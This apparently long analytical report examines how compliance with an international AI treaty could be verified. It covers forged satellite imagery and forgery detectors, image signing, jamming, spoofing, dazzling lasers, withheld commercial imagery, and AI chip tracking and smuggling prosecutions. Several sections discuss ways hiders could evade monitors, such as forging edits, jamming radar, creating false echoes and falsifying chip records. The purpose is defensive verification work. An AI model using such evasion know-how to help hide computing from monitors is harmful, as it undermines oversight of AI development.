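| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 72% | 93% |
| Co-Spy | 95% | 83% | 54% |
| SimLBR | 94% | 78% | 79% |
| UnivFD | 65% | 72% | 68% |

The two best detectors were almost perfect on familiar images but missed 21% and 28% of fakes from new generators. Co-Spy caught the most new fakes, but it also labeled nearly half of the real images from new sources as fake. A monitor would have to judge real images from new sources whenever a company launched a new satellite or changed how it processed its images.

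The five detectors did worse when Arndt and colleagues trained them on older collections. Trained separately on each of the two collections that Yerzhanuly had combined, they were 45% to 77% accurate on the new images, where guessing would give 50%. Yerzhanuly used different detectors, but the result suggests that the 95% would not hold for fakes from current generators.

False alarms limit the use of such software on a large archive. Suppose one image in 1,000 is forged, and a detector catches 79% of the forgeries and wrongly flags 2% of the real images, as AIDE did with new generators and familiar sources. In an archive of 100,000 images, it would flag 79 forgeries and about 2,000 real images. The software would be more useful as one of several checks on the few images that an accusation depends on.

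### Finding an edit inside a real image

To hide a data center, a forger would probably keep the real landscape and replace only the building and its surroundings. Most collections of fakes consist of wholly invented pictures, so they are a poor test of whether software can detect this kind of edit. *Towards a Satellite Image Manipulation and Deepfake Localization Benchmark Dataset* (Arndt, Varshney and colleagues, 2026) presents a small collection made to test this, with 30 edited images and 30 authentic ones. Some edits pasted in a piece of another picture, and others used AI to paint a new object into the scene. Each edited image comes with a map of the altered pixels, so researchers can check whether software found the right area. The researchers did not test any detectors on the collection.

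The square edits in that collection ranged from 16 to 256 pixels on a side. A 2,000-square-meter building would be about 150 pixels across at 30-centimeter resolution, so removing it would require an edit toward the upper end of that range.

The later *GDD* collection has 2,410 edited images and does include test results. TruFor, a program trained on ordinary photographs, had an F1 score of 62% at identifying the altered pixels. Its score rose to 80% after it was trained on other images from *GDD*. When the researchers trained it instead on an older collection of edited images, it scored 95% on that collection but only 27% on *GDD*.

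TruFor still had particular trouble with objects copied from elsewhere in the same picture, and with images in which AI had redrawn the whole scene to change one part. Copied objects are hard to detect because their color, sharpness and noise match the rest of the picture. All the AI edits in *GDD* came from one model. On the older collection, whose AI edits came from other tools, the version of TruFor trained on *GDD* scored only 41%, so the 80% score probably overstates how well it would detect edits made with a new tool.

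These experiments used color images. A monitor could also ask for radar and thermal images of the same place, and a forger would then have to make all three consistent.

### What signatures and comparisons can prove

Another approach is to record where an authentic image came from, so that nobody has to judge it by appearance. A signed provenance record works in three steps:

1. Software reduces the image file to a short code called a hash. Changing even one pixel produces a different hash.
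2. The satellite operator uses a secret key to sign the hash, together with details such as the time, the place and the name of the satellite.
3. Anyone with the operator's public key can recompute the hash and check that it matches the signed one.

An analyst who receives a digitally signed image can detect any change made after the signing, so the earlier the operator signs, the more stages at which the analyst can detect tampering. A signature made when a customer downloads the file would cover only the delivery, but one made on the satellite would also cover the ground station. Legitimate edits such as cropping or sharpening also change the image's hash, so each edit needs a new signature and a link to the earlier version.

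A valid signature does not prove that an image is accurate. The Dutch vendor could have signed the doctored picture of Volkel, and the signature would have passed every check. Someone who stole the secret key could also sign forgeries. Even a genuine, correctly signed image can mislead analysts if it shows a decoy or a data center disguised as a factory. Screenshots and older pictures have no signature, so a missing signature is not evidence of forgery.

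Analysts can check some of the signed details independently. Satellites follow predictable orbits that outsiders can track, so they can work out whether the named satellite was in view of the site at the stated time. The direction and length of shadows in the image should also match that time and date.

Comparing images from different providers covers one of the gaps that signatures leave, because a second company photographed the site separately. A forger would have to alter both the sharp commercial images and the coarse but free Sentinel-2 ones to erase a new building from the record.

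Comparing images from different providers is a useful check only if the providers are independent. Online map services buy many of their pictures from the same few satellite companies, so two maps may contain copies of one original. If someone altered that original, both maps would show the same false image. An agency would therefore learn more from two satellite companies in different countries than from five maps that share a supplier. A match between images also cannot rule out a disguise at the site itself, and a coarse image cannot confirm small details, such as cooling fans, that appear in a sharper one.

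### When a violator calls true images fake

A state accused of hiding a data center could say that AI made the satellite images. Jake Godin of the investigative group Bellingcat told NPR that governments would now be more likely to dismiss real images in this way. Such a denial takes almost no effort to make but may take days to rebut properly.

A claim that a real image is fake can spread quickly, as one did during the Iran war. On February 28, 2026, American strikes hit a school in the city of Minab, and Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths. Iran's foreign minister later posted a photograph of rows of small graves. Some accounts belonging to Iranian opponents of the government abroad immediately called it AI-generated, but later checks confirmed it was authentic. Mahsa Alimardani and Afsaneh Rigot (2026) argue in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* that a record of official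 lying makes true evidence easier to dismiss. The doubters here were members of the public reacting to a photograph, so the case is only indirect evidence of how governments would treat a satellite image.

Unreliable detectors would help an accused state dismiss a real satellite image as fake. With five programs to choose from, the state could publish the result of whichever one labeled the image a fake. In the Oak Ridge test, Co-Spy mislabeled 46% of the real images from new sources in this way. An accuser who relied on such software to prove an image authentic could likewise be suspected of choosing a program that labeled it real.

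How much this matters depends on what the accuser needs from others. A state that trusts its own satellites can leave the agreement or impose its own sanctions whether or not anyone else believes the image. But if it wants joint sanctions, or needs other parties to vote for an inspection, it has to convince governments that did not take the picture. Some of them may be friendly with the accused state or profit from trade with it, and they could welcome a reason to wait even if their own experts thought the image was genuine.

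Governments are harder to fool than social media users. Korda thinks fake satellite images are unlikely by themselves to start wars or influence military targeting, and worries more about panic and public opinion. Governments still have good reason to be cautious, because an accuser could forge evidence too. An accuser with real evidence may also be reluctant to settle the matter by releasing its best images, because they would reveal how good its satellites are.

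The accuser can avoid much of this argument by giving the coordinates, so that any government can order its own image from a company it chooses. Unlike a mobile missile launcher, a data center will still be there next week, and its cooling equipment will still be giving off heat. A state that denied everything would have to explain why new images from several countries showed the same building. If it removed the equipment in the meantime, the removal would leave traces and interrupt the forbidden computing.

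Governments could not check images of construction in the same way, because nobody can retake them after the hall is covered or the pods are under water. An excavation or a cable ship is visible for only a few months, and images from that period might be the best evidence there will ever be of an underground or seabed site. An agency could protect this evidence by routinely buying images of possible sites from more than one company and giving every party the hashes on the day the images arrived. The hashes would reveal nothing about the pictures, but years later the agency could use them to prove that it had not altered the files since. A party could still claim that the vendor had sold the agency a forgery.

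## Jamming, spoofing and false signals

An archive protects only the images that a satellite took and its owner agreed to hand over. A ground transmitter can spoil a radar image before anyone receives it, and a government can ask satellite companies not to sell their images. During the 2026 war in the Middle East, transmitters disrupted navigation and communications over a wide area, but outside observers lost their view of the region mainly because companies withheld images.

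### Interference with radar satellites

A radar satellite detects faint echoes, so a modest transmitter on the ground can overwhelm them. The radar's signal weakens on the way down and again on the way back, while the transmitter's signal travels only one way. The interference appears as bright streaks in the image. *RFI Removal From SAR Imagery via Sparse Parametric Estimation of LFM Interferences* (2025) includes an image from the European radar satellite Sentinel-1 in which streaks completely hide the terrain of northern Sweden near the Baltic coast. The monitor cannot see the hidden area until a later pass, usually some days afterwards.

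The interference is often unintentional. Sentinel-1 transmits at 5.405 gigahertz, close to the frequencies of many military and coastal radars. The defense publisher Janes showed a processed Sentinel-1 image from July 2021 that reveals the Swedish Navy's surveillance radars, evenly spaced along the coast. The radars were only tracking ships and aircraft, but their signals appear in Sentinel-1 images as streaks running across the satellite's path. Streaks from northbound and southbound passes cross near the transmitter, so anyone with the free satellite data could map the radars.

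Accidental interference also makes deliberate jamming hard to prove. A Twitter post alleged that Russia was jamming Sentinel-1 as it flew near Ukraine, but Armada International's *Deliberate Interference?* treats the post as an example of how quickly inaccurate information spreads. A military radar operating normally can leave streaks in satellite images that look like the effects of jamming. If monitors found such streaks near a suspected data center, they would have to rule out known radars before accusing anyone.

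The links that carry data between satellites and the ground are another target. Kratos, a company that sells satellite monitoring, reported interference with at least six commercial communications satellites between March 1 and 3, 2026, and traced it to several places in western and northwestern Iran. Similar interference could cut an agency off from inspectors or ground sensors that report by satellite, even while its cameras in orbit still worked.

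### Lasers against cameras

A laser aimed at an optical satellite can flood its camera with light, which is called dazzling. A weak laser spoils the picture only while it shines, but a strong one can permanently damage the detector. Dazzling interrupts imaging only briefly, because a satellite in low orbit crosses the sky in about ten minutes and photographs any one site within seconds.

In the best-known confirmed case, a Chinese laser illuminated an American spy satellite. Donald Kerr, then director of the agency that runs these satellites, acknowledged the incident in 2006 and said it had not materially damaged the satellite's ability to collect information. Russia has fielded a laser called Peresvet, and in 2022 a deputy prime minister said it could blind satellites up to 1,500 kilometers above the Earth, a claim outsiders can hardly check. Militaries seldom publish such incidents, so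 little is publicly known about how often they happen.

Dazzling is a poor way to hide a building because the laser has to be fairly close to it. High-resolution commercial cameras usually image a strip about 10 to 20 kilometers wide, and a laser far outside that strip puts little light on the detector. A spoiled picture would therefore reveal roughly where the building is, and a monitor could then image the area with radar, which the laser does not affect.

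### False positions and missing ships

GPS and similar navigation signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground. More than 1,100 ships in the Persian Gulf experienced GPS interference between February 28 and March 1, 2026, the first days of the war, according to Space4Peace's *Mystery GPS jammer in Iran becomes test for NASA satellites’ capabilities*. Jamming and spoofing then continued in much of the Strait of Hormuz. GPS disruption also affects about 900 flights a day.

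These techniques don't hide a data center from a camera. Even if an image carries the wrong coordinates, analysts can match its roads and rivers to a map. Monitors would lose more if they relied on drones, chips that report their own location, or ship tracking.

Large ships broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which normally takes the position from satellite navigation. A crew can switch off the transmitter or falsify its data, and a nearby spoofer can falsify the position without the crew's help. The monitor then loses the ship until another sensor finds it. According to CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026), Logan Williams of Bellingcat used frequent Planet Labs images to follow ships smuggling stolen grain, which often hid or falsified their positions. Geoawesome's *The EU Put a 24-Hour Delay on Copernicus Data* notes that radar images from Sentinel-1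 can also show traffic around Hormuz without depending entirely on the ships' signals.

Ship tracking matters to AI agreements mostly as a way to spot the cable ships that a seabed data center would need, which *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* proposes. A false position would have proved little about a cable ship in the Persian Gulf in March 2026, because more than a thousand other ships also had trouble with GPS. But so few ships can lay heavy power cables that monitors can follow each one with images.

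Researchers have had some success locating navigation jammers. GPS World describes a test on a transmitter in Iran whose position analysts had already established through signals intelligence. The researchers compared CYGNSS, a group of NASA satellites that measure reflected navigation signals, with NISAR, an American and Indian radar satellite, on days when the jammer was active (January 8 and 20, 2026) and days when it was quiet (December 15 and 27, 2025). Because the jammer's position was known, this was a good test of accuracy, but it was easier than searching for an unknown jammer.

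Even a soil-moisture satellite can detect likely jammers. A pseudonymous blogger, Nuke's, examined data from NASA's SMAP satellite for January to early May 2025. SMAP measures radiation in a protected frequency band where nobody may transmit, and some areas appeared hotter than 360 kelvin (87°C), which is too hot to be natural. The blogger matched many of these areas to Russian electronic warfare sites. Because each SMAP measurement covers an area about 40 kilometers across, the data can narrow a jammer's location to a district but not to a building.

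A jammer in space took much longer to identify. Between 2019 and 2026, University of Texas researchers counted at least 75 ten-second bursts of interference, about 12 minutes in total, that disrupted satellite navigation from Romania to Greenland, according to Defense One's *Mystery GPS outages traced to Russian satellite* (2026). The researchers first listed the satellites that were above the horizon during each burst, which narrowed the suspects to a handful. *Tests suggest Russian satellites can jam GPS on a continental scale* explains that they then needed raw recordings of the signal, which stations in Amsterdam and Trondheim had captured on February 11, 2026. The difference in the signal's arrival time at the two stations helped them trace it to a Russian missile-warning satellite.

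### What machine learning adds

A conventional jammer chooses its response from a library of known radars, which works less well against a radar that changes its frequency or pulse shape. Machine learning could help the jammer classify an unfamiliar signal and find a response by trial and error. In 2012, DARPA, the American defense research agency, began a program with this aim called Adaptive Radar Countermeasures. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this technology is in service. The Iranian interference that Kratos observed switched on and off and shifted between targets, which a human operator or a simple timer could have done without machine learning.

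Trial and error also requires feedback. An aircraft's crew can often tell when an enemy radar has lost track of them, but a state jamming a foreign spy satellite cannot see the resulting image, just as a state painting a pattern on a roof cannot see the score the monitor's software gives it. Free Sentinel-1 images would show the effect on Sentinel-1, but the results might not apply to other radars, which use different signals. Quick adaptation is less valuable against a satellite than against an aircraft, because anyone can predict a satellite's orbit hours ahead.

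False echoes are a subtler threat. Some military aircraft already carry devices that record a radar's pulse and return an altered copy, which makes the radar show a target in the wrong place. To put a false object into a satellite's radar image, a device has to keep its copies consistent over the thousands of pulses that make up the image. Generative AI could design a more convincing object, such as a factory with realistic shadows, but research on false radar scenes is mostly simulation.

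Adding a false object to a radar image is easier than removing a real one, because the real building continues to reflect the radar's pulses. False echoes would therefore work better for creating decoys than for hiding a data center. A second satellite viewing the site from another angle would probably show the false object somewhere else or not at all.

Machine learning can help repair images too. *RFI Mitigation on Raw SAR Data Using U-Net for Enhanced Signal Reconstruction* (Hendy, Al-Hourani and colleagues, 2025) applied a neural network to raw radar data to reduce interference. The more conventional method used on the Swedish image estimates the pattern of each source of interference and subtracts the patterns one at a time. It found three sources in that image. Both methods are still at the research stage. A neural network might fill a damaged area with plausible terrain that isn't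 there, so monitors would need to keep the raw data and treat the repaired area as weaker evidence.

### What intercepted signals could reveal

Monitors can also intercept the communications of the people building and running a hidden site. Intelligence agencies seldom publish what they collect, so outsiders have to judge the value of signals intelligence from older cases and from how such a project would communicate.

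| Signal | What it could reveal | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement messages | Orders for chips, transformers or chillers, with quantities and delivery addresses | Encryption, domestic suppliers, intermediaries |
| Network traffic | Which places exchange data, when, and how much | Encrypted contents, little outside traffic during training at a single site |
| Staff communications | Who works on the project, shift times, breakdowns and repairs | Encryption, restrictions on phones |
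| Radio emissions at the site | Mobile phones, handheld radios and wireless equipment | Short range, use of cables instead |

Procurement messages are probably the most useful of these, because they refer to things monitors can check. An order for chillers leads monitors to a factory, a shipment and an address. Many suppliers have to receive some version of the order, and the hider does not control how carefully each one communicates.

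**Network traffic** is less useful to monitors. Encryption conceals a message's content but usually leaves its timing, size and destination visible. A secret site serving a model to millions of users would exchange data around the clock, but a training run in one building does not have to. A finished model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which would fit on a single drive or take about 27 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Training spread over several sites produces regular exchanges, but Rahman found these hard to recognize.

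**Staff** can reveal a site without saying anything secret. In 2017, the fitness app Strava published a map of its users' exercise routes, and observers later noticed that it showed the outlines of military bases. Technicians commuting to a hidden data center could leave similar traces, though a strict ban on phones would remove some of this evidence.

Buried optical fiber gives off no radio signal that a satellite could intercept, so an intelligence agency needs physical access to the cable, a compromised device at one end, or someone inside the organization. Physical access is possible but risky. In the 1970s, American submarines attached recorders to a Soviet military cable in the Sea of Okhotsk and collected the recordings for years, until Ronald Pelton, a former US National Security Agency employee, sold the secret to the Soviet Union.

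A state could also send false messages for monitors to intercept. AI could write the emails of a sham factory, or plans for data centers that nobody intends to build. It could give each supposed employee a consistent writing style, which once would have taken a large staff. Monitors can use AI to translate and sort what they collect, but they need physical evidence, such as deliveries, to tell which messages are true. False messages are therefore most dangerous when they concern something monitors cannot observe, such as what the chips at a declared site are computing.

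### Images withheld without jamming

The longest interruption in 2026 came from a satellite company withholding its images, rather than from jamming or spoofing. Planet Labs operates more than 200 satellites and can photograph most of the world's land once a day. On March 6, it began delaying the release of new images of the Gulf by four days, CJR reports. *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (Arana, 2026) reports that Planet lengthened the delay to two weeks on March 10. On April 4, Planet said it would withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict region indefinitely at the US government's request (Shakil, 2026, Reuters).

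The stated purpose was to keep Iran from using the images to target American and allied forces. Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies told CJR that a two-week delay was enough for that, and he suspected that the indefinite hold had more to do with embarrassing revelations. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from American companies.

SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reports that access was restored in early July. Кенер's *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (2026) reports that about 250,000 images taken since March 9 became available again. Some had been unavailable for almost four months, but the satellites had kept taking pictures throughout. Jamming, by contrast, prevents a usable image from existing at all.

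The restrictions later returned. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) relayed a New York Times report of new government pressure on satellite companies. By November 30, Planet had again limited images of the region, including Gaza and southern Lebanon, according to Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026).

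American law allows the government to order licensed satellite companies to withhold images for national security, a power known as shutter control. The government has never formally used it, CJR reports, and the April request was voluntary. But the government is the companies' main customer, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026). The same article reports that the House Intelligence Committee has asked for a plan to regulate the whole industry, and that the space-commerce official Kevin O'Connell warned that China could easily supply its own images of the same places.

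The Council of the European Union's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) also ordered a 24-hour delay for public Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 images of part of the Gulf of Oman. Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026) reports that the United States had asked for the delay in May and resumed its attacks on Iran on July 7, six days before the decision. Geoawesome reports that Sentinel-1 images took less than three hours to appear on average during most of 2023. On July 29, the Council's *Corrección de errores de la Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) declared the decision's publication void, without giving a reason or mentioning the delay. Hunterbrook Media's *EU Restricts Public Access to Satellite Imagery Over Red Sea* describes another apparent restriction, on Sentinel-2 images.

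Observers found inferior substitutes. *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap* (ISS Tracker, 2026) reports that European companies supplied images but could not match the near-real-time service of the larger American operators. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) recounts how The Washington Post used 128 satellite images released by Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against Sentinel-2 imagery. The Post's journalists found damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites.

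Coarse public images can thus help authenticate sharp ones from an interested party, but they do not show what that party left out. In older Planet images, the journalists found ten damaged or destroyed structures that were missing from the Iranian release. The blackout also made true pictures easier to doubt. Many people dismissed an Iranian picture of a crater at an air base in the United Arab Emirates until the mapping company Soar Atlas compared it with Airbus images and found the same damage (*Spotting Fake Satellite Imagery*, 2026).

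Delaying satellite images by a day or even two weeks does little to hinder a search for data centers, because data centers don't move. Withholding images indefinitely is more serious, especially for states and international agencies that have no satellites of their own. Under an AI agreement, the United States could keep watching China with its own satellites while asking American companies to withhold images of American sites. Buying satellites only partly solves the problem. Kelevitch notes that the United Arab Emirates got its radar satellites through a partnership with the Finnish company Iceye, and Pakistan launched its satellites from China, so both still depend on foreign suppliers.

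### When jamming gives a site away

A jammer beside a secret data center could reveal the site to monitors, which is a good reason not to jam a single site in peacetime. The Swedish coastal radars were visible even to a civilian satellite, and a data center needs protection for years, which gives monitors many chances to locate the transmitter. Sentinel-1, NISAR and Iceye's satellites use three different frequency bands, so one narrowband jammer would not stop them all. Radar jamming also would not affect an optical camera on a clear day. Jamming might itself violate an agreement, since past arms control treaties banned interference with national technical means.

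The argument is much weaker where interference is routine. In the Persian Gulf in March 2026, a new transmitter would have been one among many. Owners of legal data centers might also want to jam the navigation of approaching drones, now that drone strikes have hit several Amazon data centers. If many did so, a jammer would no longer distinguish a secret site from an ordinary one.

Interference over a wide area also gives monitors less information about any particular building. If it affected everything within 100 kilometers, they would have about 31,000 square kilometers to search. At the lowest commercial price of $15 per square kilometer, photographing that area once would cost about $470,000. A government could easily afford this, but its analysts would still have to recognize the data center in the pictures. A hider could enlarge the search area by also jamming places with no data center.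 Locating the jammer does not help if it is in orbit, as monitors could not infer the location of any site on the ground from the Russian satellite's position.

Withholding images reveals even less, because it can cover a whole region and requires no equipment near the site. But it can attract attention if the region's boundaries become public. The European decision listed the corners of its restricted zone, which enclosed about 105,000 square kilometers of sea.

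Monitors of a finished data center can usually wait out interference or a loss of images. Jamming during construction could do more lasting damage, because monitors cannot later photograph the stages they missed.

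## Tracing AI chips and false records of where they went

Jamming a satellite or withholding its images can hide a building, but the chips inside it still had to be made, sold and delivered. By tracing chips from the factory to the buyer, monitors can look for missing chips instead of suspicious buildings. Smugglers taking American AI chips into China have often falsified records of where the chips went, so researchers have court papers and trade records to study, which they lack for hidden data centers.

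### Why follow the chips

Scher and Thiergart would track chips partly because small data centers are hard to find and there are few chip factories. They also argue that chips are closer to what an AI agreement regulates. If states had to report every data center above 5 megawatts, inspectors would still have to check hundreds or thousands of buildings for AI chips, and most would have none.

Low treaty limits also weaken tracking less than they weaken searching, because a registered chip keeps its serial number no matter how small the site is. Koopmanschap and Barten find no cluster size at which tracking stops working, although a thief needs fewer chips to break a stricter limit.

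The method depends on how an AI chip is defined. Gaming graphics cards can also train models, and Scher and Thiergart warn that if people learned to pool these cards effectively, monitors might have to watch consumer hardware, which would seriously intrude on privacy. They expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice anyone collecting the cards in large numbers.

### From the factory to the server room

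Production starts with lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. A chip factory, or fab, turns each wafer into dozens of processors, while other companies make the memory. A packaging plant then joins processor and memory into one unit, the first complete AI chip in the process. Server makers mount the chips in servers, usually eight to a server, and the buyer installs the servers in a data center.

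| Stage | Main companies | What monitors can count | Why the count may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | Machines delivered | Shows where chips could be made, but not how many |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Wafers and working processors | Factory may overstate defects |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory stacks shipped | Other products use memory too |
| Packaging | TSMC | Finished chips | Rival plants may grow |
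| Server assembly | Supermicro, Dell, Asus and others | Servers and serial numbers | Many sellers and resellers |
| Installation | Data center owners | Working chips in racks | Owner may show copies or borrowed machines |

Packaging is the best place to start a register, because few plants do it and every finished chip passes through one of them. The earlier stages provide a cross-check. If a fab made a million good processors and falsely reported 2% of them as defective, it could divert 20,000, but it would also need memory for them and a packaging plant willing to assemble them without registering them. Inspectors could catch the fraud by watching the fab destroy its rejects.

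Koopmanschap and Barten think this kind of monitoring would be sufficient today. If it failed, governments could halt production at the few plants involved. They think a secret fab for advanced chips is infeasible for now because it would be too large and complex. That would change if a treaty's limits fell far enough for simpler chips to matter.

Chips get harder to track once they leave the packaging plant, because many more companies handle them. The largest known diversions involve finished servers on their way to a customer.

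### The chips without a known owner

Even a perfect register would not include chips sold before it began. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains how Epoch estimates how many chips exist and who has them. Epoch starts with the revenue of Nvidia and other vendors, then uses company disclosures, analysts' estimates and news reports to assign the chips to buyers.

Koopmanschap and Barten use a world total of 20.2 million chips from this data, but Epoch AI counts H100-equivalents rather than chips, so one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to particular companies. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to Chinese owners as a group and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving on the order of a million untraced.

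That figure limits the size of the largest hidden cluster, because a cluster cannot contain more chips than have been made. If monitors can account for all but a million H100-equivalents, a secret cluster can have at most a million, and only if it contains every untraced chip in the world. A million H100s would also draw about a gigawatt, so power and cooling would probably limit any single site to fewer.

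The limit is less certain than it looks, because the million is a judgment about what further tracing would find and is only 5% of an uncertain total. According to its *Changelog* (2026), Epoch AI found in April 2026 that it had failed to subtract some of Oracle's chips, which had inflated the "other" category by about a million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say whether they used the corrected data. If they did not, their 3.36 million should be about 2.4 million.

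Monitors may also know who owns chips without knowing where they are. Epoch AI's data cover ownership, so a state could move a domestic company's chips to a secret site without changing any of these figures. The limit therefore holds only if owners can show monitors the chips recorded as theirs.

The world total has grown too. By December 2026, the five largest sites in Epoch AI's data center database alone held nearly 4.9 million H100-equivalents, almost a quarter of the older world total. If the untraced share has stayed the same, the untraced stock has grown in proportion.

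A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which drafted the strictest of the proposed treaties, has guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. This range covers chips still missing after inspections under a treaty, unlike the million that public data cannot account for today. The researcher stresses that nobody knows the true number, and expects it to shrink as old chips fail and investigators find others.

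Even the low end would matter under the strictest treaty, since 10,000 H100-equivalents could exceed its training limit in a little over a day. Half a million of them, running at half their theoretical speed, would exceed 10²⁷ FLOP in about three weeks.

### Smuggling cases in court

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the prosecutions that followed show how people falsify records of where the chips went. Most of the details below are allegations that no court has yet tested.

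In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers through a company in Southeast Asia. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, that company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and falsely claimed to be their final user. A logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. At least $510 million worth went there in a few weeks in April and May 2025.

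Auditors sent by the manufacturer, which news reports identify as Supermicro, counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say the auditors were looking at dummies, non-working copies of servers that had already left for China. In December, just before an inspection by the US Commerce Department, some of the group allegedly moved serial-number stickers onto dummies. Ting-Wei Sun, a broker in the group, then allegedly posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

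Surveillance cameras had recorded the preparations. The Justice Department does not say what first made investigators suspicious, but the indictment notes that the supposed user had nowhere to store or run so many servers, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out.

Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, as AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports. Supermicro's co-founder, Wally Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant is still at large. Supermicro is not a defendant.

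In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people over a scheme involving 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. They described a senior Nvidia manager as its "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). EconoTimes adds that 74 of the servers allegedly reached China. The scheme was far smaller than the Supermicro case, but just one of these servers has more computing power than the 16 H100-equivalents that the strictest draft treaty would leave unmonitored. The charges also suggest that a register's reliability depends on the people who enter the records.

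Suppliers have sometimes stopped a sale themselves. In another American case, the defendants allegedly tried to buy 232 servers for about $62 million and ship them to China through Thailand. According to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, employees of the chipmaker, probably Nvidia, found the sale suspicious, and the server company put the order on hold and returned the deposit. One of the defendants then asked for 500 H100s and supplied a certificate naming a different Thai company as the user.

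In other cases, a quick look at the buyer would have raised doubts. Janford Realtor, a Florida company, allegedly helped send 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China, although the Department of Justice says the company never took part in a real estate transaction. In October 2026, prosecutors charged the owner of a California technology company with using false paperwork and third countries to smuggle servers worth over $300 million (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026).

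These cases are imperfect evidence of what would happen under a treaty. The smugglers were mostly private traders working for profit, and a government could give a front company real offices, a real warehouse and official papers. But Chinese law does not forbid the sale of these chips, so the smugglers only had to deceive people outside China. If China joined a treaty, smugglers would face enforcement both inside and outside the country, unless the Chinese government was the one cheating.

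### How much gets through

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It used two approaches to reach this figure.

The diversion estimate adds up allegations from court papers and journalists, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Most of that comes from two cases, with about 141,000 from the Supermicro servers and 111,000 from Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 in Megaspeed's data centers. The missing 50,000 may not have gone to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

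Epoch AI then had to guess what share of smuggling is detected. Its median guess was 25%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and its range was 10% to 80%. This guess is the main reason the final range is so wide.

For the resale estimate, it multiplied the number of vendors on China's gray market by the number of chips each might sell in a year. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000 chips. These similar results are reassuring because the methods use mostly different evidence, although some of the same chips probably appear in both.

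Other estimates are lower, but they are not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work through 2025 and estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's resale model also uses parts of the CNAS study, so an error in the study's assumptions about vendors could affect all three estimates.

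Smuggled chips probably make up a large part of the untraced stock. Vendors first sold them to apparently legitimate customers outside China, so Epoch AI would have counted many of them under "other" owners. Most are probably doing ordinary commercial work in Chinese data centers. But under a treaty, their users would have a reason not to declare them, because they would have to admit how they got the chips.

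Comparing customs records from both ends of a trade route can also help reveal smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would produce this gap, because a trader who lies to Malaysian customs may have no reason to lie to Chinese customs. A gap can also appear when goods pass through a third country or when the two customs services classify them differently. The comparison can show that something is wrong with a trade route, but it does not identify the shipments.

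Investigators can also find individual shipments, but in much smaller numbers. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that studies illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips in trade data that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the gap between the Malaysian and Chinese figures. C4ADS also found 56 restricted chips in the public purchasing records of Chinese universities and research institutes. It counted only chips that the documents named and says the true volume is almost certainly larger.

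Some chips can be transferred without forged papers. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports on a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned companies in the United States that had acquired advanced chips. Some then leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would require licenses, but it exempted buyers headquartered in the United States. That exemption could allow arrangements like those CBS described. A register that lists only the legal owner would also miss them.

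### Checking where a chip is

Several proposals would have the chips themselves help prove their location. The usual method relies on the time a signal takes to travel:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. Because the signal has to go out and back, a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds can be at most 750 kilometers away. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 500 kilometers. Network delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

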